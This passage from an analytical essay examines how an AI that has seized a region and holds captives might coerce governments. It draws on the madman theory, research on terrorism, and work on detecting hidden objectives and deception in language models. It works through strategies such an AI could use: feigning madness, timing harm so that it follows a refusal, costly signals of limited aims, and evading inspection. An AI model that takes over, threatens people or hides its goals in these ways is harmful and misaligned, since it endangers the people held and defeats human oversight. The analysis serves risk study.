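The madman theory is the idea that a coercer can gain from seeming irrational. Ellsberg set it out in another of his 1959 lectures, *The Political Uses of Madness*. McManus (2019) explains in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. One is unpredictability, where the victim thinks the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is having abnormal payoffs, such as not caring about the losses a war would bring, but acting rationally on them. Either kind can lead the victim to believe a threat that a normal person would never carry out.

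Schelling made a similar point when he wrote that being fully rational and in control of oneself doesn't always help deterrence. Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. He reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg has since told McManus that he meant the idea as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

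Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, illustrate the theory with a game of chicken between a large car and a small one. The driver of the large car normally has the advantage because a crash would hurt her less. But she may have to swerve if the other driver is drunk and ignores the danger. An AI that seemed indifferent to its own destruction might similarly frighten governments that have much stronger forces.

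The formula shows a weakness in Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer. An AI that is 1% likely to do anything is also 1% likely to harm the captives after they concede. This unpredictability adds the same amount to p and r, so the gap between them stays the same. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, the economist Sandeep Baliga asks why anyone would change their behaviour for a truly mad leader. To gain anything, he says, the "madman" has to do something crazy when people refuse and be accommodating when they comply.

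McManus builds this distinction into a classification of leaders whom others see as mad. Some seem to calculate rationally from extreme preferences, while others seem to act on anger or delusion without weighing the consequences. In either case, the madness may appear only on certain issues or under provocation, or it may run through everything the leader does. The table shows the effect McManus expects on coercion and the case chosen to illustrate it:

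| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Only on some issues or when provoked | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In all circumstances | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration) | Harmful (Qaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

A leader who will accept any loss to gain one region makes a strong threat over it, and opponents can give up that region without much fear of setting a precedent. The limited AI is similar to this leader. If a leader seems to have extreme preferences about everything, opponents expect endless demands and may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger. A leader who may lash out when provoked gives opponents some reason to comply, but less than one who is certain to attack, because they may hope to refuse without being attacked. If the attacks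 come from mood swings, complying does little to prevent them.

The British reaction to Hitler in 1938 shows that it matters which kind of madness people see in a leader. In September, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad", but after meeting Hitler he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences, and that they gave way because they believed, or at least hoped, that these concerned only uniting Germans. In the three-type example, this means they assigned a high probability to the limited type. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, where few of the people were German, and within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland. Hitler's threats were no less believable than they had been in September, but Britain no longer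 believed his promises.

### How well apparent madness has worked

The madman theory has only modest historical support. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in work that McManus cites, found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Talmadge and Seitz also judge that leaders who tried the strategy mostly failed.

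In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first statistical test on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. The reputation made it harder for leaders to deter challenges. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt them too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, in which opponents don't trust a leader they think is mad to keep the peace. According to the summary of a similarly titled talk, this problem is worst for leaders with very strong reputations for madness.

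*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) is more favourable to the theory. Schwartz ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages over foreign opponents but also hurts the leader significantly at home, which may cancel out those advantages. An AI has no voters to lose, so it might keep more of the advantage than a president would. It could still lose human allies who didn't want to depend on something that seemed deranged.

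An AI would also find it easier than Nixon did to seem mad. Nixon had been in national politics for two decades, so foreign governments had some idea of how he normally behaved. Nobody would know what was normal for a new AI. Its preferences might really be as strange as the ones Ellsberg's blackmailer pretends to have, and governments could believe this without the AI having to pretend.

But McManus's argument assumes that opponents already know which kind of madness they face. A coercer benefits from a reputation for being extreme about one thing and reasonable about the rest, which an opaque AI has difficulty acquiring. Governments may believe that the AI doesn't value human life, but they have much less reason to believe that it would harm the captives only after a government refused its demands. Payne's simulation offers limited evidence of this problem, since the AI model that deliberately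 used unpredictability was also the one its opponents trusted least.

### The aims people infer from violence

People who see extreme violence tend to assume that its perpetrators have extreme aims. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that this is the main reason terrorism fails as coercion. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he examined 28 groups that the US State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations. Together they achieved 7% of their 42 policy objectives. All the successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved their objectives, even modest ones.

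Abrahms explains this with correspondent inference theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory holds that people infer what someone wants from the effects of his actions. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room becomes quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. Similarly, citizens who see bombs kill their neighbours and spread fear conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society. They then doubt that any concession would satisfy the bombers, whatever the official demand is.

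One of Abrahms's cases is Russia's conflict with Chechnya. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, the Chechens mostly fought as guerrillas against Russian troops. About 70% of Russians opposed the war, and President Boris Yeltsin agreed to a settlement that gave Chechnya self-rule in practice. In September 1999, bombs in and near apartment buildings killed 229 Russian civilians. Afterwards only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and support for granting it fell. Nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs, but most Russians blamed Chechens, and that belief changed what they thought the Chechens wanted.

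*Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* (Young 2012) describes an experiment in which Abrahms later tested the idea. American respondents read about a group that had taken American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons if its imprisoned comrades were released. In one version the hostages were unharmed, and in the other the group killed them. Respondents who read about the killings were 20% more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23% more likely to think it would keep fighting after getting its demand. The demand was the same in both versions, so the killings alone had made the promise less believable.

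Young points out that this was a single experiment on Americans, who may have been thinking of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He adds that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme aims. If so, it is often sensible to judge a group's aims by its methods. Terrorism has also sometimes been followed by the change its perpetrators wanted. Days after bombs exploded on Madrid commuter trains in 2004, Spanish voters elected a government that had promised to withdraw Spain's troops from Iraq.

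Weakness could also explain the failures, since small groups have little to bargain with. Abrahms (2013) replies that several studies controlled for groups' size, age and foreign support and still found that terrorism lowers their chance of winning concessions. Even so, these groups differ from an AI that controls a region. A bomb that kills a hundred people doesn't show that the bombers could threaten a whole country, but nobody would doubt that an AI in charge of the water supply could do far more harm. The 2006 count also leaves out campaigns for specific things such as money or the release of prisoners, so it is more relevant to a demand that governments change how they treat the AI than to an exchange of captives for electricity.

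Cebul and colleagues have a more theoretical objection. In Abrahms's account, any escalation that strengthens a threat must weaken the accompanying promise because of a mental shortcut. The three-type example suggests that a government without this bias could also come to doubt the promise, but only in response to some kinds of violence.

Suppose the AI kills everyone in a small town before the government has answered its demand. A bluffer would never do this, so the government can rule out a bluff. If a limited AI and an unlimited one are equally likely to do it, the attack doesn't help the government tell which of the two it faces. Starting from the first estimate, the chance that the AI is limited doubles to 0.6. Now p is 1 and r is 0.4, so the government has a much stronger reason to comply.

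But an unprovoked massacre suggests that the AI is unlimited. If an unlimited AI would commit one with probability 0.9 and a limited AI with probability 0.1, the chance that the AI is limited falls to 0.03/0.21, or about 0.14. The threat is now certain and r is about 0.86, so the government should refuse. On these figures, the massacre is counterproductive for the AI if an unlimited AI is more than six times as likely to commit it as a limited one.

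A limited AI that understood this would harm people only after a refusal, and would make the connection obvious. It might also choose a punishment it could stop, such as cutting off water until talks began. These choices would help it because an unlimited AI is less likely to take such care, at least until it learns that governments are looking for such care.

### Misjudging what the AI can do

Opacity can also hide an AI's strength. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war, and that this disagreement could cause one. A deal would normally leave both sides better off than war, but they won't see that if each is too optimistic about winning. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that the AI and the governments each think they have a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total from fighting. Together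 they expect 1.04, more than there is to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

Goldstein gives several reasons why AI strength would be hard to judge. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and much of the fighting might be in computer networks instead of over territory. Some weapons that work on people, such as germs and poison gas, may not affect machines. AIs learn their methods in training instead of having programmers write them, so people have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals, and it may behave unexpectedly when conditions change.

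Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein expects disagreement partly because AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects people to be overconfident. Some may assume AIs will always be docile tools, put the chance of a human victory at 100%, and so see no reason to bargain.

This argument is about who would win and doesn't directly concern what the AI wants, but it still affects the government's decision. A government that overrates its chance of freeing the captives by force will set p too low, because it expects a rescue to prevent the harm. It will also set C too high, because it thinks a concession would give up a likely victory. Both mistakes make it more likely to refuse an AI that can carry out its threat.

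Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when nobody knows what an AI can do. That helps an AI with weak forces, which can claim abilities it doesn't have. But governments know a weak AI has reason to bluff, so they have reason to doubt a strong AI's claims too. A strong AI could respond by demonstrating its abilities harmlessly.

### Signals of limited aims

A limited AI would want the government to know that it is limited. If the government could rule out the unlimited type, the chance of a limited AI would rise from 0.3 in the first estimate to 0.375, and the chance of a bluffer from 0.5 to 0.625. Because p would fall from 0.5 to 0.375 and r would fall to zero, the threat would become less believable but the government would have more reason to comply.

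An AI can't show that its goals are limited just by saying so, because an unlimited AI can say the same things. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, and in March 1939 he occupied Prague. Small acts of restraint, such as letting a food convoy through, are also weak evidence. If a bluffer or a limited AI would certainly let the convoy through and an unlimited AI would do so nine times out of ten, seeing it happen lowers the chance that the AI is unlimited from the first estimate of 20% to only about 18%.

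The AI needs a signal that an unlimited AI would be unwilling to copy. Sacrificing something valuable, as in the earlier example of scrapping drones, isn't enough. Suppose the concession is worth 20 to a limited AI but 60 to an unlimited one, which would use it to expand. If either AI loses 15 by scrapping some drones, both will do it. If the loss is 30, only the unlimited AI gains by doing it, so a very large sacrifice could be evidence of danger.

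A useful signal therefore has to be a bigger sacrifice for an unlimited AI than for a limited one. For example, the AI might dismantle a shipyard that it would need only for carrying robots overseas. If the loss is 5 for a limited AI and 70 for an unlimited one, only the limited AI will do it in return for the concession, so the government learns which kind it faces. The signal fails if the unlimited AI has a second shipyard hidden somewhere, which brings back the problem of verifying that a commitment is real. It also fails if a limited AI needs the same equipment to defend itself. Chip factories and long-range drones are useful for both survival and conquest, so an AI that only wanted to be safe might refuse to give them up.

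A record of restraint after earlier concessions would be better evidence, and Cebul and colleagues think one conspicuous case may be enough to establish a reputation for restraint. They distinguish this from a reputation for honesty, because a state caught bluffing may still keep every agreement it makes. People could therefore still believe an AI's promise to stop even if it had once failed to carry out a threat. If it had taken a concession and then asked for more, its later promises would be much harder to believe.

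Recognisable boundaries could help too. Goldstein draws on Schelling's idea that wars often stay limited because both sides notice the same stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An attack across water clearly ends the understanding, whereas advancing slightly further along a road is only a matter of degree. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs will lack such shared markers, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. In a partial takeover the AI does hold territory, so it could stop at a river for good. But an AI with unlimited goals could also stop there until it was ready to cross, so the government would learn most by watching whether the AI still held back once crossing had become easy.

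### Reading an AI's goals from the inside

Researchers might be able to look for an AI's goals directly, which they can't do with a human leader. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Researchers have had some success using it to find secret goals they had given models as a test.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. Three discovered the hidden objective using interpretability tools, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed to find it and could only exchange messages with the model, which put that team closest to the position of a government negotiating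 with a hostile AI.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models with hidden behaviours, which the models didn't admit to when asked. Some tools that produced useful clues when tested alone gave little help to an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them. Researchers had also planted the behaviours themselves, so they could check the investigator's findings against a known answer, which nobody would have for the goals of an AI that had seized a region.

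Lie detectors address the narrower question of whether a model believes what it says. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. In their tests it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, but they still thought it too unreliable to defend against deception. *Liars' Bench* (2025), which collected more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four models, found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those a reader couldn't spot from the transcript alone.

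Even a perfect lie detector would only partly solve the government's problem. It could expose a bluffer, or an unlimited AI that had already decided to break its promise, but an AI might sincerely intend to make no further demands and then reconsider a year later, when it had more robots.

All of these methods except conversation need the model's training data, a copy of the model to run tests on, or access to its internal activity. A hostile AI has little reason to provide any of them. Governments might seize servers in data centres on their soil, but the AI could encrypt or erase what was on them, and the seizure might count as a refusal. The company that built the AI is a more promising source, since it may still have the training data and an older copy of the model. Researchers could study that copy without the AI's permission. If they found a crude, unlimited desire for resources, governments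 would have good reason to raise r. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence, because the AI could have retrained itself since it escaped, and the copy might recognise the investigation as a test.

An AI with limited aims might offer to let governments inspect it, since it would gain if they knew those aims. Governments might then treat a refusal as evidence that an AI was bluffing or wanted everything. But an inspection could also show them how to disable the AI or where its other copies were running, so even an AI that had modest aims and intended to keep its word could have good reason to refuse.
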